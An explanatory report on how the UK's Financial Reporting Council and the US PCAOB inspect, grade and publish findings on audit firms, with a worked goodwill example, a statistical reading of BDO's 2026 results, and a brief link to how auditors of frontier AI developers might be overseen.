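# UK audit inspection grades and public reports on audit firms, and what they suggest for auditors of frontier AI

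## Why auditors are inspected and what an inspector can publish

A financial audit is an independent examination of a company's annual accounts, which show what the company earned, what it owns and what it owes. The company's managers prepare the accounts, and an outside accounting firm, the auditor, tests them. The auditor's staff trace a sample of sales back to contracts and payments, attend stock counts, and question the assumptions behind estimates, such as the current value of a business the company bought years ago. The auditor then signs a report stating its opinion on whether the accounts give a "true and fair view". An audit of one organisation for one year is called an audit engagement, and the auditor keeps the evidence for it in an audit file.

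Several countries have public bodies that inspect audits. In the United Kingdom the main one is the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), and in the United States it is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). They examine much the same things but publish different parts of their findings.

### Who pays for an audit, and who relies on it

A company pays for its own audit. Its board proposes an auditor, and the shareholders almost always vote to approve the choice. In a large company, the audit committee, a small group of directors, does most of the work of choosing and overseeing the auditor. The people who rely on the audit are mostly outside the company, such as investors deciding whether to buy its shares or banks deciding whether to lend to it.

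Sir John Kingman reviewed the FRC for the British government in 2018. In a letter to the business secretary that year, he wrote that the real customers for an audit are the outside users of the accounts, "but the customers are not buying the service". He described the auditor's obligations to those users as distant, but its commercial relationship with the company whose accounts it checks as close. He added that a 1990 House of Lords decision had left UK investors, unlike those in the US, with practically no way to sue an auditor.

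The audit committee is supposed to solve this conflict of interest by acting for the shareholders, but Kingman doubted that committees worked as well as most people told him, because auditors did not show more scepticism. He also suspected that the companies with the weakest committees were often the ones most in need of a challenging audit. He considered having a public body appoint auditors and set their fees, which no country then did, but decided against recommending it, largely because investors opposed the idea. The conflict therefore remained, and inspection is one of the few checks on it.

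Ordinary market pressure does not ensure good audits, because outsiders cannot judge an audit's quality from the auditor's report, and the audit file stays with the firm. If a company's accounts are right, a careless audit will end in the same opinion as a thorough one, and investors will find no trace of the carelessness. Audit firms have suggested that their regulator should learn from aviation safety. Kingman's *Independent Review of the Financial Reporting Council* (2018) pointed out that airlines already have overwhelming commercial reasons to prevent crashes, whereas auditors' commercial reasons to be stringent are much weaker.

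A corporate collapse is not a dependable sign of a bad audit either. Companies fail for reasons that no audit could have prevented, and many people expect auditors to detect more fraud than professional standards require, a mismatch that accountants call the expectations gap. Nor does a bad audit always mean bad accounts. In its *Audit Quality Review (overview)* (2023), the FRC cautions that even its worst grade for an audit does not necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong. The PCAOB gives a similar warning, because its inspectors can see the auditor's records and the company's public disclosures but have no direct access to the company's managers or books.

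### How the two regimes arose

The American regime came out of the collapse of the energy company Enron at the end of 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved accounts that hid much of the company's debt. Until then the US profession had largely policed itself, with firms reviewing one another's work. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, whose stated purpose was to protect investors by making corporate disclosures more accurate and reliable. The Act created the PCAOB and put it under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the securities markets. It also tightened the rules on auditors' independence. Among other changes, EY (2017), one of the four largest audit firms, lists a ban on selling certain other services to a company the firm audits and a requirement that lead partners hand over a client after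 five years instead of seven.

The Act, as now codified in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, requires the Board to inspect each firm that regularly audits more than 100 "issuers" (broadly, companies whose securities the public can buy) every year, and smaller firms at least once every three years. J. Robert Brown Jr., then a member of the Board, said in a 2020 speech, *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, that the Board typically inspected more than 160 firms a year that audited issuers, and looked at 50 to 55 audits at each of the largest.

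The FRC, which Kingman called "a rather ramshackle house", acquired its responsibilities in stages. Before 1990 the accountancy profession's own bodies oversaw accounting standards and paid for the work. The FRC took over that oversight in 1990, added corporate governance in 1992 and audit in 2005, and became the UK's "competent authority" for audit under European law in 2016. It is still a company limited by guarantee, and in 2018 part of its income still came from a levy that companies paid voluntarily.

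Kingman's review followed the collapse of Carillion, a large construction and outsourcing company, in January 2018. Two parliamentary committees had accused the FRC of being timid and too close to the firms it regulated. The government's business department published Kingman's report that December, with 83 recommendations (BEIS, 2018). The main one was to replace the FRC with a new statutory regulator, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority. Eight years later, the FRC has not been replaced.

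Another of his proposals did go through. In 2018 the profession's own bodies decided which firms could audit important companies. The Kingman Review found that when the FRC was worried about a whole firm, as opposed to one bad audit, it was "almost powerless" to do more than publish its concerns. The FRC now keeps the register of such firms itself and can attach conditions to a firm's registration, according to its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026).

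Professional bodies still carry out most UK audit inspections. The FRC inspects the audits of public interest entities (PIEs), which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers, along with certain other large audits. It delegates the rest to the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), its Scottish counterpart and Chartered Accountants Ireland. These bodies inspect audits of private companies, charities, pension schemes and smaller companies on AIM, London's junior stock market. They examined 1,252 audit files in 2025, while the FRC examined 116 in its 2025/26 cycle, 103 of them at the six largest firms. They are also membership organisations for the accountants whose work they check. Kingman described them as in effect the firms' trade association, and thought self-regulation acceptable in some circumstances but not for the audits that matter most to the public.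 In the US, by contrast, the PCAOB oversees all auditors of listed companies, whatever their size.

### Single audits and the system behind them

Inspectors in both the UK and the US examine two things, the first of which is individual audits. They open the file of a completed audit, choose the areas where a mistake would matter most, talk to the people who did the work, and decide whether the evidence was good enough to support the auditor's opinion. At the FRC, the Audit Quality Review team does this and gives each audit one of four grades, from "good" to "significant improvements required".

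Inspectors also examine the firm's quality management system, meaning its arrangements for making its audits good. These cover matters such as which clients the firm accepts, how it assigns staff, how it keeps its auditors independent of the companies they audit, and what it does when its own checks find a poor audit. The FRC calls this a "system of quality management" and the PCAOB calls it a "system of quality control". American inspectors also look at how a firm pays, promotes and disciplines its partners, to see whether it rewards good auditing or winning business.

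Inspectors need to look at a firm's systems because they can inspect only a small share of its audit files. In 2017/18, by the Kingman Review's figures, the FRC inspected 126 of the roughly 2,350 audits in its remit. Inspectors can infer little about other files from a fault in one until they know its cause. If a team failed to challenge a client's forecast because one manager was careless, the problem may end there. But if the cause was that the firm brings in its senior reviewers too late, the same fault is probably present in audits that will never be inspected. In March 2026 the FRC announced a change of approach that puts more weight on firms' systems and uses inspections of single audits partly to test whether those systems work.

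The two kinds of inspection can produce different results for the same firm. In 2026 the FRC reported no findings on the quality management system of KPMG, another of the four largest firms, but reported weaknesses in how some KPMG teams had audited impairment (whether an asset has lost value). EY had needed to repair severe deficiencies in its whistleblowing procedures, which an inspector could miss even after reading many audit files. The PCAOB tells readers not to infer a fault in a firm's system from faults in its audits, however many there are.

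### Four kinds of information

By the end of an inspection the inspector holds four kinds of information that it could publish or withhold.

The most specific thing an inspector can publish is the grade of a named audit, which would show shareholders how well the auditor had checked their own company. The FRC sends this grade in a confidential report to the audit firm and the chair of the company's audit committee. It publishes a list of the audits it has inspected, without the grades. The PCAOB has traditionally given no grades. In Part I of its inspection reports, which is public, it describes the serious faults it found, audit by audit. It replaces each company's name with a letter, as in "Issuer A", and usually adds the industry.

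Brown argued that this anonymity was a choice, because nothing in the Act forbids the Board to name the companies. He cited Kayla Gillan, one of the Board's first members, who recalled that the original board had split on the question and that the SEC had opposed naming the companies because it feared for their share prices. As a result, an American audit committee may never learn that inspectors found fault with its company's audit unless it asks the auditor and the auditor chooses to answer. In Britain, the committee's chair routinely receives the inspectors' report on the audit.

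A firm's tally, the number or share of its inspected audits that received each grade, is less specific. The FRC publishes this by name for the six largest firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC). It has issued *Audit Supervision Reports* on each major firm since 2012, and combined them into a single annual volume in 2026. A reader of a PCAOB report can make a rougher tally by counting how many of the inspected audits had serious faults. Both regulators discourage league tables. The FRC does not intend its review for direct comparison of firms, and the PCAOB does not offer its reports as a "balanced report card". Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, and they inspect only a small number at any one firm, so a tally is some evidence about a firm but a poor estimate of the quality of all its audits.

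The UK and the US differ most in what they publish about a firm's quality management system. The FRC publishes its main findings on each of the six largest firms, but for the next six it gives the details only to the firm concerned. The PCAOB puts its criticisms in Part II of the report, which by law stays secret unless the firm fails to fix the faults within 12 months.

Finally, neither Britain nor the United States publishes the inspector's own deliberations, such as working notes, internal disagreements, and exchanges with the firm before a conclusion is reached. American law also protects inspection documents from disclosure in court. In *Bennett v. Sprint Nextel Corporation* (2012), people suing the telephone company Sprint asked for what its auditor, KPMG, had written to PCAOB inspectors about the Sprint audit. The judge refused, according to *Court Considers Sarbanes-Oxley Act Privilege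 for PCAOB Inspections*, by the law firm WilmerHale. In Britain, the FRC's supervisors, who deal with the large firms throughout the year, do much of their work and reporting in private.

| Information | UK (FRC) | US (PCAOB) |
|---|---|---|
| Grade of a named audit | No; only the list of inspected audits is public | No; describes serious faults, with the company's name replaced by a letter |
| Firm's tally of grades | Yes, by name for the six largest firms | No grades, but a count of audits with serious faults |
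| Findings about the firm's quality management system | Yes for the six largest firms; the next six get the details privately | Secret unless the firm fails to fix the faults within 12 months |
| Inspector's deliberations | No | No; protected by law |

The main argument for withholding inspection findings is that confidentiality makes firms more candid. In a court brief, the Center for Audit Quality (2009), the trade body of the American audit firms, argued that Congress wanted a "constructive dialogue" between inspectors and firms and saw confidentiality as critical to it. A firm that expects its admissions to be published or used in court will presumably admit less. But publication gives outsiders information they can act on. The FRC (2026) presents its annual review as a help to investors and to audit committees, which can use it when they choose an auditor. Brown stressed that publication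 also affects the firms, because none of them wants a public report of its failings on a particular client's audit, and the main way to avoid one is to have fewer failings. The candour argument is strongest for deliberations and for weaknesses a firm reports about itself, and weaker for a grade, because inspectors base grades largely on a file that the firm has to show them anyway.

The same choice will arise if private auditors start checking frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Such an auditor would test a developer's claims about safety and security using information that outsiders cannot see. The developer might well choose and pay the auditor, and the public would be as poorly placed to judge the auditor's work as shareholders are to judge an audit of a company's accounts. Somebody would have to inspect these auditors and decide how much to publish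 about a single audit, an audit firm's record, and how the firm is run.

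## How the FRC chooses, inspects and grades an audit

The FRC inspects audits in yearly cycles, after the auditor has signed the report. Almost all the audits in its 2025/26 cycle covered financial years that ended between June 2024 and May 2025. An inspection therefore usually comes too late to improve the audit it examines, and the firm may already have started the same company's next one. The main use of an inspection is to change how the firm does later audits.

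### Choosing the audits

The FRC inspects audits at the twelve largest firms every year, and at the others at least once every three or six years, depending on which public interest entities they audit. In 2025/26 it inspected 19 or 20 audits at each of the four largest firms, 14 at BDO, 10 at Forvis Mazars and 13 at all the other firms combined. An inspection visit to one of the smallest firms may cover only one or two audits.

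Within a firm, the FRC mainly selects audits where a mistake is likely or would do the most damage. Its *Approach to Audit Supervision* (2023) gives some of the warning signs: the company is in financial difficulty, many investors are betting that its share price will fall, its accounts depend heavily on uncertain estimates, or its auditor found weak internal controls in earlier years. The FRC also considers when it last inspected the company's audit and what grade it gave. It exchanges information with the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers. Every December, it announces the industries it will concentrate on.

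Until 2026 the FRC also aimed to inspect the audit of every company in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies on the London stock market, at least once every five years. It dropped that aim in *An evolved audit supervision approach* (2026) because it plans to grade fewer audits at firms that consistently audit well. It is also adding some ungraded inspections.

In its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2025* (2025), the FRC warned readers not to extrapolate from the audits it inspected, because it had chosen them largely for their risk. For the 2025/26 cycle, it added a sample of lower-risk audits that its usual criteria would not have selected, all at the six largest firms. It found no significant difference in quality between the two groups.

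If later years show the same result, the published tallies are a better guide to a firm's whole portfolio than the warning implies. But the FRC gave no figures for the comparison, and the sample cannot have been large, because the six firms had only 103 inspections in total. If 25 of those were lower-risk audits, a difference of ten percentage points would be only two or three audits. The FRC still advises care in extrapolating.

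### Reading the file

The FRC's inspectors are experienced auditors, and some specialise in particular industries or in IT. They do not repeat the audit or read the whole file. On every inspection they look at how the audit team assessed the risks, how it planned its work and what it told the company's audit committee. Beyond that, they choose the areas that matter most to the company's accounts. In 2025/26 their most frequent choices were:

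- revenue
- write-downs of long-term assets
- the auditor's oversight of other teams working on parts of the same group
- journals, the entries in a company's books, which a dishonest manager could use to alter its results
- valuations of investments, property and financial assets
- provisions for losses, such as loans that a bank expects customers not to repay

The FRC's inspectors choose which areas of an audit to review, and they do not test it against every relevant rule. A grade of "good" therefore applies only to the areas they chose, and they could miss a serious fault elsewhere in the file.

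When the inspectors find weaknesses, they discuss them with senior members of the audit team, including the engagement partner, who leads the audit. This lets the firm point to evidence the inspectors have overlooked. The FRC said in 2023 that it listens to firms' views but does not expect firms to treat the process as a negotiation.

The FRC's Director of Audit Quality Review decides the grade, according to the FRC's 2023 description of the process. Before that, a panel of senior inspection staff reviews the evidence and challenges the inspection team's conclusions, and then a director does the same. The Director of Audit Quality Review can consult the FRC's advisers when a case is complex or finely balanced. In exceptional cases, a firm can ask for a reconsideration. A panel of advisers then reviews the case independently of the staff who made the original decision and makes a recommendation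 to the Executive Director of Supervision, whose decision is final.

The firm and the audit committee's chair receive a confidential report containing the grade, the findings, the firm's proposed response and any examples of good practice. The FRC also offers the chair a call to go through the findings (FRC, *Key findings and good practice*, 2025).

### What the four grades mean

The grade depends on how serious the inspectors' findings are. A "key finding" concerns the amount or quality of the audit evidence, the soundness of an important judgment, or another important matter. An "other finding" is less serious, but the FRC wants the auditor to take specific action on it in future audits. The FRC defines the four grades as follows.

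| Grade | Findings | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Good | None | The inspectors found nothing that merited a finding in the report |
| Limited improvements required | One or more other findings, but no key findings | The auditor should make limited improvements |
| Improvements required | One or more key findings | The auditor should make more substantive improvements and correct the problem in future audits |
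| Significant improvements required | One or more key findings | The auditor should make significant improvements, and there is likely to be some doubt about whether its opinion on the accounts was appropriate |

Inspectors grade an audit by how serious its findings are, not by adding up points. A single "key finding" leads to "improvements required" or worse, while an audit with ten "other findings" and no key findings still gets "limited improvements required". The FRC chooses between the two lowest grades by how significant the key findings are. Its public totals combine the two highest grades, so an audit with a key finding is not counted as satisfactory.

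### An example: writing down goodwill

Suppose a listed company bought a chain of garden centres for more than its shops, stock and other identifiable assets were worth after deducting its debts. The excess appears in the company's accounts as an asset called goodwill. Every year the company must check whether the chain is still worth the amount shown in the accounts. If it is worth less, the company must write the goodwill down, which is called an impairment and reduces its profit.

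The accounts show the chain at £220 million, including £80 million of goodwill. The company's managers expect the chain to produce £15 million of cash next year, and expect that amount to grow by 2% a year. They choose a discount rate of 9.5%, which is the yearly return that investors would want from a business with this much risk. To value a steadily growing stream of cash, they divide next year's cash by the discount rate minus the growth rate:

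£15 million ÷ (0.095 − 0.02) = £200 million

The chain is worth £20 million less than the accounts show, so the managers write the goodwill down by £20 million. (Real companies usually forecast the first few years separately, but their results depend on the same kinds of assumption.)

The auditor has to test these assumptions, because small changes to them have large effects. If the chain will produce only £13.5 million next year, it is worth £180 million, and the write-down should be £40 million. The managers also have a reason to be optimistic, since a large write-down suggests they overpaid. In this example, an error of more than £10 million would matter to the company's investors.

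The four cases below apply the FRC's definitions to different versions of this audit. A real grade would also depend on what inspectors found in the rest of the file.

**Good.** The audit team compares the managers' past forecasts with what happened, and checks the new forecast against recent trading and independent data on garden centres. Its valuation specialist separately calculates a discount rate range of 9.2% to 9.8%. Those rates would put the write-down between about £12 million and £28 million, so the managers' figure is within £10 million of both ends. The file records what the team asked, what it learned and why it accepted the answer. The inspectors have no findings.

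**Limited improvements required.** The team does the same work but does not record in the file how it checked one small assumption, that new leases will save £150,000 a year in rent. That saving adds £2 million to the chain's value, which is too little to matter much. The inspectors raise an "other finding", and the team should document such checks next year.

**Improvements required.** The managers' forecast includes £1 million a year from a new online shop. The team asks the managers about it and accepts their explanation without looking for outside evidence. Without the shop, the chain would be worth about £187 million and the write-down would be about £33 million. The inspectors raise a key finding because the team failed to test an assumption that could change the accounts by more than £10 million. However, the shop's first few months of sales appear elsewhere in the file and are in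 line with the forecast, so the inspectors have no particular reason to doubt the auditor's opinion.

**Significant improvements required.** The file contains figures showing that, since the end of the financial year, the chain has produced 10% less cash than the managers forecast, and minutes of a board meeting where the directors discussed closing shops. The team accepts the £15 million forecast without asking the managers to explain. If the shortfall continues, the write-down should be twice the size of the one in the accounts. The inspectors now doubt whether the auditor should have said that the accounts gave a true and fair view.

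Even in the last case, the accounts may be right. Perhaps bad weather delayed the spring season, and sales recovered fully by the summer. If the firm later establishes this, it may conclude that £20 million was a reasonable figure. The audit would still deserve its grade, because the team did not have that evidence when the firm signed the report. In other cases the accounts are wrong. On one BDO audit in the 2025/26 cycle, the team did too little work on the value of a parent company's investments and missed a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to affect readers' decisions.

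Problems like those in the example are common. In 2025/26, the FRC raised more key findings about impairment than about any other area, most often because the audit team had not properly evaluated or challenged the managers' main assumptions.

### What can follow a poor grade

The FRC asks the firm to respond to every finding in the report, whatever the grade. After either of the two lowest grades, it may also require the firm to take remedial action or to reconsider whether its opinion on the accounts still stands. It may check later audits to see whether the firm has dealt with the problem.

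If the problem lies in the firm as a whole, the FRC can attach conditions to the firm's registration. In one case that the FRC describes without naming the firm, it required the firm to carry out an audit quality improvement plan and develop its quality management system. The firm reported regularly on progress. Once the FRC saw improvement, it replaced the conditions with undertakings, which are commitments that a firm agrees with the regulator. The FRC was to review these after a year.

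A poor grade is not a legal finding that an auditor broke the rules. The FRC has a separate procedure for deciding that, which it revised on 1 July 2026. Under the FRC's *The Audit Enforcement Procedure* (2026), an official called the Designated Officer considers whether there is a question of a breach, and can refer the case to the FRC's board. In practice the board usually leaves the decision to its Conduct Committee, which includes some of its non-executive members. If the committee finds reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it chooses among five responses, taking the public interest into account:

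- no further enforcement action
- constructive engagement, in which the FRC and the firm work privately on improvements
- published constructive engagement, which is similar but appears on the FRC's website
- an accelerated procedure, in which the FRC's chief enforcement lawyer considers the case mainly on evidence that the regulator already has
- an investigation

The FRC's inspection and enforcement staff partly overlap. According to its *Audit Enforcement Procedure Consultation Feedback and Decision Statement* (2026), the Designated Officer, who decides which cases reach the committee, will usually be the Executive Director of Supervision. The Executive Director heads the inspection side and has the final say when a firm asks the FRC to reconsider a grade. The rules do bar practising auditors and anyone who has worked for an audit firm in the previous three years from serving as Designated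 Officer.

An investigation goes further than an inspection. Besides the audit file, investigators may obtain the team's emails, WhatsApp messages and draft working papers, and interview the people involved. Both the firm and the individual auditor can face financial penalties.

Few poor grades lead to an investigation. Across the 2023/24 and 2024/25 cycles, the FRC gave 70 audits one of the two lowest grades. Between April 2023 and June 2026, it opened 17 investigations under its audit enforcement procedure, including any that began with a complaint or an outside referral. It opened 31 constructive engagements over the same period.

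The FRC's *Annual Enforcement Review 2026* describes one of these engagements without naming the firm. Inspectors had found serious weaknesses in an audit of 2021 accounts, especially in the team's work on expected loan losses. The firm concluded that the team had lacked expertise and that its own guidance was inadequate. It improved the guidance and set up a group of specialists to help its audit teams. The FRC then read some of the firm's working papers from the next three years' audits to see whether the work had improved. Engagements that ended in 2025/26 took an average of 17 months from when the FRC opened the case.

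### How consistent the grades are

The FRC acknowledges that its inspectors use judgment to decide how serious a finding is, and reasonable inspectors could disagree. In the goodwill example, another inspector might have classed the untested online shop as an "other finding", because its early sales supported the forecast. The audit would then have received the second-highest grade and counted as satisfactory in the public totals. At a firm with 14 inspected audits, one such change would raise the satisfactory share by about seven percentage points.

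The FRC's main safeguards are its written definitions, the two rounds of review and the rule that one director makes the final decisions. These should catch a careless or unusually harsh inspector and help the FRC treat similar cases alike. But the reviewers start from the inspection team's conclusions and are unlikely to notice a bias they share with the team.

A better test would be to have two teams grade the same file without seeing each other's grades, then compare the results. The FRC does not appear to have published such a test. Its 2023 account of quality control also does not include figures on how often reviewers change a grade or how often a firm wins a reconsideration.

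At firms outside the largest six in 2025/26, the professional bodies rated 92% of the audits they inspected as good or generally acceptable, while the FRC gave its two highest grades to only 46% of those it inspected. The FRC suggests that the difference may partly reflect the size and complexity of the audits it inspects. That is plausible, but stricter grading by the FRC would produce the same pattern. Because the inspectors examined different audits, comparing their results can't show how much each explanation contributes.

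When the FRC consulted on its new approach to supervision, the professional bodies wanted more emphasis on learning and cultural change and less on grading. Users of audits wanted more explicit indicators of quality and more comparisons between firms. The FRC has kept its grades but will give fewer of them.

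## The July 2026 results and BDO's low grades

On 22 July 2026 the FRC published the results of its 2025/26 inspection cycle. It had inspected 116 audits and given 79% of them one of the two highest grades, which count as satisfactory. The share was also 79% the year before, when it inspected 120 audits. The number with the lowest grade, "significant improvements required", fell from ten to three.

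In *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026), the Centre for Public Interest Audit, a policy group, called that fall "the clearest positive". It may well be a real improvement, but the numbers are small. If each of those 13 audits had been equally likely to fall in either year, chance alone would still produce a split of ten to three or wider about 9% of the time.

The FRC also gives its results for the past five years alongside those of the professional bodies, which inspect the same firms' simpler audits. The table shows the percentage of inspected audits that were satisfactory, which the professional bodies call "good or generally acceptable".

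| Cycle | FRC, six largest firms | FRC, other firms | Professional bodies, six largest firms | Professional bodies, other firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | 74% | 22% | 90% | 72% |
| 2022/23 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 76% |
| 2023/24 | 74% | 21% | 88% | 85% |
| 2024/25 | 86% | 38% | 90% | 81% |
| 2025/26 | 83% | 46% | 92% | 92% |

The FRC calls the recent improvement at the smaller firms encouraging. The share of satisfactory audits rose from 38% in 2024/25 to 46% in 2025/26, but these percentages imply six satisfactory audits in both years, out of 16 inspected in the first and 13 in the second. The FRC also inspects a different mix of these firms each year, and it advises particular care in interpreting the trend.

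BDO's result lowered the average for the six largest firms. The percentages imply that 86 of the six firms' 103 inspected audits were satisfactory. BDO had seven satisfactory audits out of 14, so the other five firms had 79 out of 89, or 89%.

### BDO's record

BDO is the UK's fifth-largest accounting firm. It audits about 6,800 organisations, and at the end of 2024 the FRC was responsible for inspecting 206 of those audits. The table combines figures from the FRC's 2026 review and its *BDO LLP Audit Quality Inspection and Supervision* (2025).

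| Cycle | Audits inspected | Good or limited improvements required | Improvements required | Significant improvements required | Share satisfactory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020/21 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 44% |
| 2021/22 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 58% |
| 2022/23 | 13 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 69% |
| 2023/24 | 13 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 38% |
| 2024/25 | 14 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 50% |
| 2025/26 | 14 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 50% |

In 2025 the FRC called BDO's results "significantly short of expectations" and told the firm to urgently reassess how to improve. In 2026 it acknowledged some improvements but said that overall quality had not risen as much as it expected and that "the level of recurring findings remains unacceptable".

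The recurring findings mostly concern auditors who accept what a company's managers tell them. On six of the 14 audits in the latest cycle, the file did not show that the team had properly challenged the main assumptions behind the value of assets or liabilities, such as property or provisions. On five of those six, the FRC also found too little evidence to support the team's use of its own valuation experts. On three audits, the lead partner or the independent reviewer had not challenged the team's work enough. In its 2025 report, the FRC had already found problems with BDO's quality control procedures for the fifth year in a row and with its audits of revenue for the sixth.

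The FRC traces part of the problem to BDO's quality management system. When an inspector finds a fault, the firm is supposed to find the cause and correct it. BDO has sometimes been so slow that it may not find the cause until after the next audit. The firm also concluded that the deficiencies in its system were severe but not "pervasive", meaning they did not affect the whole system. The FRC thought BDO had not sufficiently justified that conclusion.

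BDO had made specific changes to improve eleven of the audits that the FRC reviewed in the cycle, and four of the eleven still required improvement. The FRC cites this as evidence that the changes do not work consistently. But if all eleven were among the 14 graded audits, then all seven of BDO's satisfactory audits had the changes, and all three audits without them were unsatisfactory. That is weak evidence that the changes help, because chance alone would produce the same pattern about one time in ten.

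### BDO's reply

BDO accepts the findings. It issued a short statement on the day of publication, *ARAQ (Annual Review of Audit Quality) report* (2026), in which its head of audit, Dominic Stammers, said the firm was encouraged by its progress but had more to do to make its audits consistently good. In a longer response printed in the FRC's review, BDO argued on three grounds that its audits were already improving.

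BDO's own inspections give better results than the FRC's. Its internal reviewers rated 89% of the 119 audits they examined in 2025 as good or acceptable, up from 67% in 2024. The FRC has not checked these figures. BDO's scale is also more lenient than the FRC's, because its top category can include an audit with a few key findings of limited significance.

BDO also points out that none of the inspected audits that went through its "enhanced real-time reviews" received the lowest grade. In these reviews, a central team checks an audit before the firm signs its report. But only one of all 14 inspected audits received the lowest grade, so this result would be unsurprising even if the reviews made no difference.

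The argument about timing is stronger. BDO introduced the enhanced reviews for periods ending from December 2024, but the 14 audits covered financial years that ended between June 2024 and March 2025, so some came too early to benefit. The next cycle should be a fairer test.

### What 14 audits can show

Even if BDO's audits had not changed at all, its results would vary from year to year, because the FRC inspects so few of them. A confidence interval gives a sense of how much. Suppose that the 14 audits were a random sample of all the BDO audits that the FRC could have inspected. A 95% Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the sample. A true rate *p* is inside the range if the sample's result is within 1.96 standard errors of it. For a sample of *n* audits, the standard error is:

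√(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If 27% of BDO's audits were really satisfactory, the standard error for a sample of 14 would be √(0.27 × 0.73 ÷ 14), or about 12 percentage points. BDO's result of 50% is 23 points higher, which is about 1.96 standard errors. The bottom of the range is therefore about 27%. The same calculation in the other direction gives a top of about 73%.

| Sample | Satisfactory | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
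|---|---|---|---|
| BDO, 2025/26 | 7 of 14 | 50% | 27% to 73% |
| Deloitte, 2025/26 | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| Firms outside the six largest, 2025/26 | 6 of 13 | 46% | 23% to 71% |
| BDO, five cycles to 2025/26 | 35 of 66 | 53% | 41% to 65% |
| Deloitte, five cycles to 2025/26 | 81 of 91 | 89% | 81% to 94% |

The ranges for BDO and Deloitte in 2025/26 overlap slightly, but the gap between the firms is still unlikely to be a coincidence. Together they had nine unsatisfactory audits out of 34. If chance alone decided which audits those were, seven or more of the nine would be BDO's only about 1.4% of the time. Over five cycles, the ranges do not come close to overlapping. (Adding up five years of results ignores any change in a firm's quality during that time, but the gap is too wide for this to matter much.)

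The evidence for changes from one year to the next is much weaker. In July 2024 the Irish broadcaster RTÉ quoted the FRC as saying that BDO's results had "declined significantly from 69% to 38%", which was a fall from nine satisfactory audits out of 13 to five out of 13. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in four, and a change as large as BDO's move from four audits with the lowest grade to one about one time in three. The FRC warns that changes between years do not necessarily mean that a firm's audits have become better or worse.

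The FRC applied that principle to Forvis Mazars in 2026. The firm's results fell, but the FRC did not take this as a sign of overall decline, because the five-year trend was upward and it had seen the firm repairing its quality management system.

### The effect of choosing risky audits

The intervals above assume random samples, but the FRC mainly chooses audits that look risky. Suppose 30% of a firm's audits are high-risk, and half of those are satisfactory, compared with 80% of the rest. An inspector who looks only at the high-risk audits will report that 50% are satisfactory, but the figure for the whole firm is 71%. A larger sample of high-risk audits would not correct the error.

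Choosing risky audits to inspect can also distort comparisons between firms. If one firm's riskiest clients are struggling companies with poor records and another's are large banks with strong finance departments, their auditors face different difficulties. Even if inspectors grade both firms consistently, the grades could give a misleading impression of which firm audits better.

The FRC found no significant difference between the results of high-risk and lower-risk audits. This is some reassurance, but only a large difference would have shown up in so few audits. If 25 of the 103 audits at the six largest firms were lower-risk, the two groups' results would have had to differ by about 17 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Only a few of the lower-risk audits can have been BDO's, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether BDO's 50% is typical of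 its other work.

### Comparing the firms anyway

The FRC does not intend its review for direct comparison of firms. On the same page, however, it suggests that audit committees may find the review helpful in a tender, when a company invites audit firms to compete for its audit and the committee has to compare them. The FRC also plots the six firms' results on one chart and observes that BDO's are lower than the others'.

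The FRC takes a similar position on the statistics it publishes separately on matters such as staff workload and partners' involvement in audits. It said in its press release that these are not a league table, but its *Firm Metrics* (2026) describes them as "easy-to-use, consistent, and comparable".

Journalists readily rank the firms. In 2025 a trade article, *FRC warns BDO of need to improve audit quality*, placed BDO "at the bottom of the class". On the day of the 2026 results, *Regulator flags BDO’s ‘unacceptable’ audit issues for fifth year in a row* (Harris-Davison, 2026), in the London business newspaper City AM, reported that BDO had performed worst of the six.

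The City AM article gave the right figures, but its wording went further than the FRC's. It said the FRC had flagged an "unacceptable" standard of audit quality for the fifth year in a row. The FRC had called the level of recurring findings "unacceptable", and had separately said that BDO's inspection results had been unsatisfactory for five years.

The article also described a £6.5 million fine from November 2025, which BDO paid at a 10% discount. That case came from the FRC's enforcement side. According to the FRC (2025), a senior manager created false audit evidence and committed other dishonest acts between 2015 and 2019 without the firm noticing. A reader could easily mistake the fine for a consequence of the July grades.

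Still, the newspapers' main comparison is sound. BDO's results have been well below Deloitte's for years, and small samples cannot explain the gap. But the figures can't support a ranking of the firms at the top. Deloitte's result fell from 95% to 90% in 2025/26 because it had two unsatisfactory audits out of 20 instead of one. An audit committee would be unwise to choose between two bidders on a difference that small. The CPIA advises committees to ask whether the team that would do their audit has enough time and expertise, however good the firm's average is.

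### What happened after publication

The most definite consequence for BDO is more inspection. For the next cycle, the FRC plans to grade more of BDO's audits than it normally would for a firm of this kind. It will also carry out four ungraded follow-up inspections to check whether BDO has fixed the problems on those audits. Two wider reviews will cover auditors' behaviour and how the firm corrects its faults. Deloitte, by contrast, will have 17 graded inspections, down from 20, and one follow-up.

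These measures result from supervision. The FRC knew the grades before it published them and could have done all of this in private.

The FRC can go further and restrict what a firm does. Accountancy Today's *FRC warns BDO and Forvis Mazars over audit performance* reported a warning that the two firms might lose the right to sign off their biggest clients' accounts if their work did not improve. BDO was still auditing listed companies in September 2026, including the investment platform AJ Bell and the pub company Young's. The FRC wrote in 2025 that it had taken "appropriate regulatory measures" over BDO, but did not say what they were. It keeps most conditions on firms' registrations private, so outsiders cannot tell whether BDO is subject to any.

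Why BDO began its reforms is less clear. The firm elected a new managing partner in late 2024, a few months after the FRC published the 38% result. The new leaders made audit quality a main part of the firm's strategy, set up an executive group to oversee it and greatly expanded the checks on audits in progress. Embarrassment over the published result may have contributed to these changes, but the FRC had also demanded an improvement plan and was supervising the firm closely. BDO has not said how much each of these mattered.

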